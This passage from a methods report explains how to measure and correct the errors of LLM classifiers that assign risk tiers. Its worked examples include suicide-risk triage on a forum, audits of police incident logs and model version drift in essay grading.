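At every boundary, the new criteria cut over-rating by more than two-thirds but roughly tripled under-rating. One in five emergencies now gets a label below the top one, up from one in fifteen.

An error of two tiers crosses two boundaries, so the mean absolute error and the signed bias can both be calculated from the totals in the last row. For the old prompt, the mean absolute error is (565 + 17) / 1,000 = 0.582 and the signed bias is (565 − 17) / 1,000 = +0.548. Half of that mean absolute error comes from the boundary between none and low, where a mistake doesn't change what staff have to do. A builder could therefore greatly reduce the mean absolute error without preventing any unnecessary reviews.

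Accuracy within one tier has the opposite problem: it counts some of the most important errors as correct. All 5 misses under the old prompt and 11 of the 13 under the new criteria were moderate messages rated low, which is only one tier off.

Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the tiers, doesn't measure how far a wrong label is from the correct tier. It depends only on the number of correct labels in each tier and on how many items each tier has in the reference and in the model's output. Suppose the old prompt had rated its 5 missed messages high instead of low, and 5 of the 20 harmless messages it rated high had been rated low instead. The totals would be the same and macro F1 would still be 0.43, but there would be no misses and 5 fewer false alarms.

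*BenGER* (2026), a test of how well models grade German legal reasoning, reports several statistics, including a separate kappa for the pass mark. A model's scores can correlate well with human grades even when the two differ on who passes. The equivalent for the forum is to report false alarms and misses at the action line, then errors at the emergency boundary.

Publishing the whole table is better still, because it can reveal a pattern that nobody thought to measure. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compares GPT-4o's ratings of chatbot conversations with those of individual clinicians, in 1,350 pairs. In the most common disagreement, the clinician rated a conversation "Best Practice" and GPT-4o rated it "High Potential for Harm". GPT-4o's ratings had an agreement of 0.98 across five runs, so averaging repeated runs would have left those disagreements in place.

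### How disagreement among experts limits the score

All of these measures treat the reference label as correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are truly serious, and one expert puts each message on the right side of the action line 90% of the time. The expert would mark 90 of the serious messages as serious, but also 90 of the 900 harmless ones. A model that made no mistakes would flag 100 messages, 90 of which the expert had marked. Its measured recall would be only 50% (90 of 180), and it would seem to under-rate risk.

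If three such experts make their mistakes independently, their majority vote would mark about 97 of the serious messages and 25 of the harmless ones, and the perfect model's apparent recall would rise to 79%.

Experts don't always make independent mistakes, though. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 chatbot replies on eight factors. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the 0.40 the researchers cite as the usual minimum. The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm.

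Some raters scored consistently higher than others, with average gaps of up to 1.69 points on five-point scales. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and a third about cultural context. If raters hold different views of good care, adding more of them would not reveal a correct answer. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that erases those views, and they recommend keeping the individual ratings.

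In Krishnan and colleagues' study of Reddit posts, the three psychiatrists agreed far better. Each pair disagreed on only two or three of 20 posts, with kappas between 0.938 and 0.957. Sorting a post into one of four written tiers is probably easier than judging the quality of a reply, and clear criteria may have helped. But 20 posts are too few to tell how well the psychiatrists would agree on the boundary between Ideation (a passive wish to die) and Behavior (thoughts of a method or access to means), which was hardest for every automated method.

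Attainable agreement varies so much that staff should measure it before judging the model. Rao and Callison-Burch score each human rater against the average of the others, much as they score the models. On a set of essays by English learners, their best model gave exactly the right score 51.0% of the time, close to the human raters' 51.4%.

### Telling an over-rating model from a lenient expert

If the model rates messages higher than the expert's reference ratings, either the model rates them too high or the expert rates them too low. The simplest check is to have several experts label the same messages and compare their average tiers. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four people rated how far chatbots had recognized a user's delusions. One rater averaged 2.47, while the other three averaged between 2.09 and 2.21. Weighted kappa was about 0.69 between that rater and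 the others, and between 0.91 and 0.95 among the other three. The study used the median rating for each item, which one high rater can barely change.

Staff can then compare the model with each expert separately. If it rates messages higher than every expert does, the model is probably over-cautious. If it rates them higher than one expert does and lower than another, whether it looks over-cautious depends more on whose labels serve as the reference than on the model.

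When only two experts score each item, the rule for rounding their average can change how accurate a model appears. In the essays that Rao and Callison-Burch used, almost half the averages fell halfway between two levels. One model appeared to score essays 0.46 levels too low when the researchers rounded those averages up, but was almost exactly right when they rounded them down.

A more formal method estimates the item's severity and the rater's threshold together. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used it on social media comments that people had rated for hatefulness. For a single question such as the forum's, the model reduces to

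log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − α − τ_k

where p_k is the probability that a rater chooses tier k, θ is the severity of the item, α is the rater's threshold and τ_k is the extra step needed to reach that tier. Raising α by 1 divides the odds of choosing the higher of two neighboring tiers by about 2.7. Raters who label the same items reveal their thresholds by how their labels differ, and the estimate of each item's severity can then allow for who rated it.

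Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the severity of 70 comments using more than 200 human ratings of each. All nine of their main models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had lower thresholds than the median human, so they called comments hateful at lower severity. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds. The models were especially likely to apply the general label "hate speech", but less likely than expected to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence. A small forum won't have 200 ratings per message, but it can compare its experts' thresholds by having them label overlapping sets of messages.

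Errors in an expert's ratings can make a model appear to pull its ratings toward the middle of the scale. The expert's lowest tier will include some messages rated too low by mistake. An accurate model will rate those higher, so it will seem to over-rate the bottom tier. It will seem to under-rate the top tier because some messages there were rated too high. To check for this, Sunkavalli grouped English essays by one human rater's scores and compared the models' scores with a second rater's. The models still scored weak essays too high and strong ones too low in two of four sets, but the pattern was absent in the third set and reversed in the fourth. Staff who see such a pattern should repeat the comparison with a second expert before trying to correct it.

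Agreement among models can't replace comparison with human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch found that their models agreed more with each other than with the human labels on all seven sets of ordered ratings. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the scoring instructions without using human labels made five models agree more with each other but not with people.

Once staff know which way a model leans, they can partly correct for it. At a pass mark of 600, the harshest of Sunkavalli's cheap models failed 56% of all essays when human graders had passed them. Adding the model's average error, estimated from 100 human-graded essays, back to its scores cut this share to 10% but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. The correction removed the model's overall harshness but not its disagreements with human graders about individual essays.

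### A validation on 50 Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues used a model to rate how far Claude conversations could disempower users, for example by distorting their view of reality. To check the model's ratings, they had one person label 50 conversations on seven scales, each running from none to severe, for a total of 350 labels.

The conversations came from a collection that users had given feedback on. The researchers kept only the English ones, balanced them by the severity that earlier classifiers had predicted, and included extra conversations predicted to be "severe". Severe cases are so rare in ordinary use that a random sample of 50 would probably have contained none.

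| Model | Exact match | Within one level | Wrong by one level | Wrong by two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.29% | 96.29% | 77 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.71% | 90.29% | 51 | 34 |

The last two columns are calculated from the percentages. Sonnet matched the human label slightly more often, but it made more than twice as many large errors. Sharma and colleagues chose Opus because more of its ratings fell within one level of the human label.

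This design can show that large errors were uncommon even in a sample with many severe predictions, and it gives a reason to prefer one model. But the two percentages don't show whether Opus rated severity too high or too low, so its 77 one-level errors could have inflated or reduced the study's counts of "moderate or severe" conversations.

The sample is also poorly suited to finding misses. It included only a small group of conversations that the earlier classifiers had rated "none", so it could contain few severe conversations with that rating. Severe predictions were far more common in the sample than in ordinary traffic, so the sample's error rates can't be applied directly to published counts.

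With only one labeler, the rate at which two people would have agreed is unknown, so 74% could be close to the attainable maximum or well below it. The 350 ratings are also not independent, since seven come from each conversation. The 95% margin of error on the exact match rate would be about 5 percentage points if they were independent, but about 12 if all seven ratings of a conversation tended to be right or wrong together.

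Sharma and colleagues also checked the cheaper model used to select which conversations to rate. On 5,000 conversations, it discarded 12% of those that the full classifier rated moderate or severe on any scale. That comparison used no human labels, so it can't reveal cases that both models missed.

### Comparing two prompts on the same items

The forum ran both prompts on the same messages, which allows a more precise comparison than two separate samples would, but only if staff keep both labels for each message. Of the 100 serious messages, the old prompt missed 5 and the new criteria missed 13. The strength of this evidence depends on how many messages both missed, which the totals don't show.

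Let N be the number of serious messages, b the number of these that only the new criteria missed, and c the number that only the old prompt missed. The difference in miss rates is (b − c) / N, with an approximate 95% interval of ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N. The sign test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as b to c if each of the b + c messages were equally likely to fall on either side.

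| Missed by both | Only by new criteria (b) | Only by old prompt (c) | Extra misses per 100, with 95% interval | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 8 (2.7 to 13.3) | 0.8% |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 8 (1.4 to 14.6) | 4% |
| 0 | 13 | 5 | 8 (−0.2 to 16.2) | 10% |

The new criteria almost certainly miss more messages if they missed the same five and eight others, but the difference could be due to chance if the two sets of misses didn't overlap. The drop in false alarms is much more certain. Even if the two sets of false alarms didn't overlap, the interval for the reduction of 155 runs from about 126 to 184.

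Because the number of extra misses is uncertain, it is also uncertain whether the new criteria were worthwhile. They were if a miss did less harm than about 19 wasted reviews, but given the middle row's interval for extra misses, that break-even figure could be anywhere from about 11 to 110. The forum's own estimate of 20 falls within that range.

For measures such as kappa, which have no simple formula for the interval, staff can use the bootstrap. They draw 1,000 messages at random from the batch, allowing repeats and keeping both labels with each message, and calculate the difference between the two kappas. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If several messages come from one person, staff should draw people instead of messages, because messages from the same person aren't independent, just as Sharma's 350 ratings aren't.

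Two prompts may still differ in accuracy when the interval for the difference includes zero. Rao and Callison-Burch count two models as equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy lies within 5 percentage points of zero. Of 27 comparisons between a cheap classifier and three language models, 8 showed a clear difference, 8 met the test for equivalence and 11 were inconclusive. Only four of the clear differences remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Staff who try ten prompts and keep the best are also making many comparisons, so they should check the chosen prompt on messages they haven't used yet.

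Under the new criteria, the number of emergencies that received the top label fell from 28 to 24 out of 30. Even if four emergencies lost the label and none gained it, a split that uneven would occur by chance 12.5% of the time, so the batch is too small to show whether the new criteria are worse at recognizing emergencies. A split of 6 to 0 would be convincing. If the new criteria really remove the top label from 13% of emergencies and never add it to any, staff would need about 60 emergencies for an 80% chance of seeing at least six losses.

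Some apparent differences between prompts are only variation between runs. When Rao and Callison-Burch asked GPT-5.6 Luna the same 82 questions twice, it gave the same answer both times to 71 of them. Staff should therefore run each prompt more than once and check that results differ more between prompts than between runs of the same prompt.

The same paired method can detect a change in a model after an update. Sunkavalli had old and new versions of five models grade the same essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points out of 1,000, required about 100 essays.

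## From test results to real alerts and published counts

In the forum's last batch, one message in ten needed a response. If the forum added a general chat area and that share dropped to one in a hundred, the precision of the rewritten criteria would fall from 66% to 15%, even with the same error rates. This is because nearly all the extra messages would be harmless, and each could cause a false alarm.

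### Precision at different base rates

If π is the base rate, then

precision = recall × π / [recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

The numerator is the share of all items that are correctly flagged, and the denominator adds the share that are wrongly flagged. Holley and colleagues tested an ensemble on synthetic journal entries and found a recall of 94% and a specificity of 91%. The table shows what those figures would mean for a service that receives 10,000 entries a day.

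| Base rate | Right flags a day | False alarms a day | Misses a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3,760 | 540 | 240 | 87% |
| 10% | 940 | 810 | 60 | 54% |
| 1% | 94 | 891 | 6 | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 899 | 1 | 1.0% |

The test had a base rate of 40%, so its results match the first row. At 1%, staff would get 985 alerts a day, and reading them at three minutes each would take about 49 hours. With the same recall, specificity would have to rise to about 99% for half the alerts to be right at that base rate.

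Even this forecast is rough, because the 91% comes from only 75 entries, 7 of which the ensemble wrongly flagged. The true figure could plausibly be from 82% to 95%, which at a base rate of 1% means about 450 to 1,800 false alarms a day.

Even among people at high risk, the share of real messages that relate to suicide can be below 1%. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) collected what teenagers typed on their phones. Trained staff labeled 171,468 entries from 22 participants and found 749 that related to suicide, or 0.44%. GPT-4o mini caught 86% of these and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the other entries, but its precision was only 36%, which implies about 1,150 false alarms. A list of words and phrases adapted to teenage slang caught the same share, with a precision of 57%.

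In a younger group at lower risk, only 34 of 54,221 entries were related to suicide. Bloom and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o mini on that group, but if its error rates had stayed the same, its precision would have been about 7%.

### Test sets with too many serious cases

Holley and colleagues set their generator to include suicidal thoughts in half the entries, so the high base rate came from the design. That is reasonable because a random sample would contain too few serious cases to measure recall. But it is a mistake to quote precision or overall accuracy from such a set as if these figures described the service.

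Specificity can change too, because it depends on which harmless items the test contains. GPT-4o mini's specificity was between 87% and 92% on the synthetic journal entries and, by the counts above, about 99.3% on the phone entries. The two studies used different prompts and definitions, but the content probably matters as well, since most of what people type on a phone has nothing to do with distress. Applying the journal results to the phone data would have predicted a precision of at most 5%, but the actual figure was 36%. A test could also overestimate precision if real traffic contains song lyrics, film plots and jokes that the test left out.

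A test with no harmless items can't measure false alarms. Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, surveyed 180 people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm, violence from a partner, or substance misuse. The researchers turned each person's answers into a short case description, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet named the right type of risk in all 180. The models could therefore tell the three types apart when each description centered on one of them. But because every case involved risk, a program that always answered "risk" would also have detected it every time. Vowels and colleagues caution against treating the result as evidence of performance in real clinics.

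### Auditing flags and unflagged items

Once a classifier is running, staff can measure its errors on real traffic with two random samples. A sample of flagged items gives the precision, and a sample of unflagged items shows how many serious cases the model missed.

Suppose a forum receives 20,000 messages in a month and the model flags 2,640 of them. Staff draw 200 flagged and 500 unflagged messages at random, shuffle them together, and label them without seeing the model's tiers. Of these, 132 of the flagged messages and 7 of the unflagged ones needed a response.

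- Precision is 132 / 200 = 66%, so about 1,742 of the 2,640 flags were right.
- The miss rate among unflagged messages is 7 / 500 = 1.4%, so the model missed about 243 of 17,360.
- Recall is 1,742 / (1,742 + 243) = 88%.
- The base rate is 1,985 / 20,000 = 9.9%.

Recall is much less certain than precision. With seven misses in 500 messages, the true miss rate could be from about 0.6% to 2.9%, which puts recall between 78% and 95%. Staff can improve the estimate by drawing most of the second sample from messages rated "low", since 12 of the 13 misses in the forum's test had that rating. They then need to calculate the miss rate for each tier separately and multiply it by the number of messages in that tier. The sample should still include a few messages rated "none", because a miss there would otherwise go unnoticed.

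Random samples of unflagged items are a poor way to estimate recall when serious items are very rare. In the phone data, GPT-4o mini missed about 105 entries out of roughly 170,000 that it left unflagged, or one in 1,600. A sample of 500 would probably have contained none of them. That result would only show that the miss rate was probably below 0.6%, so recall could have been as low as 39%. Bloom and colleagues could measure recall well only because staff had labeled every entry from the 22 participants.

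Auditors also need to check whether each flag meets the service's threshold for action, not just whether it is on topic. Staff in the same study read all 8,247 entries that the word list had flagged in one group of teenagers. Of these, 4,399 (53%) related to suicide. But by the study's estimate, only 14.5% of the suicide-related entries expressed the writer's own current and sincere suicidal thoughts or behavior, and 20% were jokes or exaggeration. For a service that responds only to the first kind, about 8% of all the flags were correct. A service that also responds to entries from worried friends would count more of the flags as correct.

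### Correcting a measured rate

Companies and researchers also use classifiers to estimate how common a problem is. If the service in the first table published its flagged share as the share of entries showing danger, it would report 9.9% when the true figure was 1%. The flagged share is a mixture of right and wrong flags:

observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

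Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the service, this is (0.0985 + 0.91 − 1) / (0.94 + 0.91 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 1%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend this correction, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They also show when the uncorrected rate will be too high, which with these error rates is whenever the true rate is below 60%. A published count of a rare risk will therefore usually be too high, even if the classifier has no particular tendency to over-rate.

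When the true rate is low, a small change in specificity can greatly change the corrected rate. If the service's specificity were 92% instead of 91%, the same 985 flags would give a corrected rate of 2.2%. At 90%, the corrected rate would be −0.2%, which is impossible. Holley and colleagues' 75 harmless entries are too few to distinguish between these specificities.

By Lee and colleagues' formula for the margin of error, the service would need about 17,000 labeled harmless entries to estimate the 1% rate to within half a percentage point, even with unlimited unlabeled entries. Labeling about 1,500 random entries by hand would give the same margin without a classifier. They find that a classifier saves the most labeling when the true rate is near 50%. On one public set of human preferences between chatbot answers, none of the seven models they tested was accurate enough to beat hand labeling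 alone.

The correction also fails when a classifier barely separates serious items from harmless ones. The formula divides by recall + specificity − 1, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires to be nonzero. At zero, the classifier flags serious and harmless items equally often, so its flags carry no information. Close to zero, small errors in the estimates cause very large errors in the corrected result.

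Borrowed error rates can also mislead. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a test in which a language model judged whether two others, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, had answered biology questions correctly. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the shared correction magnified the resulting error. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval more than 100 points wide.

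The forum would run the same risk if it compared teenagers with adults using error rates measured only on adults. If the model rates teenage slang as more dangerous than it is, the corrected figures could make teenagers' posts look more dangerous than adults' when only the vocabulary differs.

The two-sample audit avoids the formula by directly estimating how many flagged and unflagged items are serious, but its results apply only to traffic with a similar base rate.

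### Vulnerable people in police incident logs

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, used an audit to correct counts of incidents involving mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence or homelessness. Their data were 2,977 incident logs from a British police force, covering one area over three months, with identifying words removed.

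The logs were too sensitive to send to an outside company, so the researchers ran a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on a secure machine. They first trained it on 10,000 examples that GPT-4o mini had labeled from Boston police reports. They split long logs into segments of up to 400 words, which gave 3,850 segments. For each indicator, the model quoted up to two pieces of evidence or answered that there was none. If it found any, it rated the evidence weak, moderate or strong.

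The model labeled every segment five times for each indicator. It was consistent when it found no evidence, but its ratings of how strong the evidence was often varied between runs. "Moderate" was the most common label in only 84 of 15,400 cases. Relins and Birks therefore reduced the scale to three labels. Roughly, they classed a segment as "no evidence" or "strong evidence" if at least three of the five runs gave that label and the other runs' labels weren't too different, and as "uncertain" otherwise.

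Some of the researchers' rules contributed to the over-count. An incident took the highest label of any of its segments, so longer logs had more chances to be flagged. Five weak ratings made a segment uncertain, even though the prompt defined weak evidence as evidence with "other, better explanations". The raw count of incidents with "any evidence" then included the uncertain ones.

One reviewer then checked 250 segments, including 40 that the model had consistently rated as having no evidence of any indicator, about 25 per indicator with consistently strong ratings, and others from the uncertain group. For every indicator, the reviewer marked the model's label as correct, too low, too high or based on irrelevant evidence. The model made errors by treating hotel stays as homelessness, hospital visits as mental illness, drinking as drug use, and a single instance of drug use as a lasting problem.

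For substance misuse, the review came out like this:

| Model's label | Segments reviewed | Had some evidence, according to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 166 | 0 (0%) |
| Uncertain | 50 | 12 (24%) |
| Strong evidence | 34 | 29 (85%) |

The model had labeled 292 incidents uncertain and 88 strong, for a total of 380, or 12.8%. Counting only 24% of the uncertain incidents and 85% of the strong ones reduces the total to about 145, or 4.9%.

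Relins and Birks used a simulation to do this more carefully and find the margin of error. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew 250 segments at random from the reviewed ones, allowing repeats, and calculated how often the reviewer had changed each label. They used those rates to relabel all 3,850 segments at random, then recounted the incidents. The median was 150 incidents, or 5.0%, and 95% of the results fell between 3.7% and 6.5%.

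| Indicator | Raw share of incidents with any evidence | Corrected share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4–26.7% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7–6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3–10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1–4.0% |

All four shares fell, but the model sometimes understated the evidence. The share of incidents with strong evidence of mental ill health rose from 12.1% to 17.1% because the reviewer upgraded 16 of the 62 uncertain segments. Lowering every label by one step would have made that share less accurate.

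The intervals probably understate the uncertainty. The reviewer found no missed substance misuse in 166 segments, so every round of the simulation used a miss rate of zero. A true miss rate of up to about 1.8% would still fit that result, and applying 1.8% to the 2,597 incidents with no evidence would raise the corrected share from 5.0% to about 6.6%. The intervals also don't account for mistakes by the reviewer, who worked alone and judged the model's labels instead of labeling from scratch. Relins and Birks argue that most corrections were obvious enough for a second reviewer to agree, which is plausible for the hotel stays but less so for borderline cases.

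Relins and Birks also considered using the police's own flags as reference labels. Control room staff had flagged 358 incidents as involving mental ill health, and the model found no evidence of it in 121 of them. The model found strong evidence in another 220 incidents that had no police flag. An informal reading of the logs suggested that staff applied the flags inconsistently or used information from elsewhere, so Relins and Birks decided against using them.

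The corrected shares are far better estimates than the raw ones, but they don't show which of the 380 flagged incidents were false alarms. Relins and Birks therefore warn against using the labels to prioritize individual cases.

### When the model changes

An error rate applies only to the model version and prompt it was measured on. If an update lowered the first service's specificity from 91% to 89%, its daily alerts would rise from 985 to 1,183 at a base rate of 1%. To anyone watching the total, this would look like a 20% increase in danger, though the entries had not changed.

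Such changes are common in essay grading. Sunkavalli compared older and newer versions of models on the same 977 Portuguese essays and found that the average score shifted with all five version changes, by more than chance could explain.

| Change of version | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
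| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

One Sonnet update made the grader more lenient and the next made it much harsher, so the direction of one change doesn't predict the direction of the next. If a school had switched versions at the second update, its students' scores would have fallen sharply even though their writing was the same. Recalibrating each version against 100 essays graded by people removed this false decline on average, but left an error of up to 13 points in most cases.

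These are essay scores, not risk tiers. All the models also ran on one company's platform, so changes to the platform could explain part of the shifts. The distinction hardly matters to a user, who receives the model and platform together. A provider may also update a model without changing the name customers use to call it. Staff should request a dated version where the provider offers one, and regularly rerun a fixed set of labeled messages to catch unannounced changes.

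The set should include plenty of messages near the action line, where a small shift will show up first. Before a planned switch, staff can run both versions on the same week of traffic and audit the messages that cross the line in either direction. They should also save the old version's answers. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study and could compare it with its successor only because Sonnet 4 had already graded the Portuguese essays.

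### What a report should state

A reader who wants to use a classifier, or to trust a count based on one, needs enough detail to redo the calculations in this section.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, including any examples | Phrases such as "any sign of" can move a threshold |
| The definition of every tier | One team's "moderate" may be another's "low" |
| The action line and the response to a flag | They determine which errors do harm, and how much |
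| The confusion matrix, in counts | Readers can calculate measures that the builder left out |
| The base rate in the test and in use | Precision in the test may say little about precision in use |
| Both error rates at each boundary, with the number of items behind them | A single score can hide a rise in misses, and a rate based on 20 items is weak evidence |
| Who set the reference labels, how often they agreed, and whether they saw the model's answers | The model can look too cautious because a labeler was lenient |
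| The exact model version and the dates of the test | The results may not hold for the next version |

Fiedler recommends stating whether a published rate is raw or corrected, which method and how many labeled items the correction used, and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers. If the classifier separates items poorly, or its error rates differ between the groups being compared, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method that gives the most favorable number.
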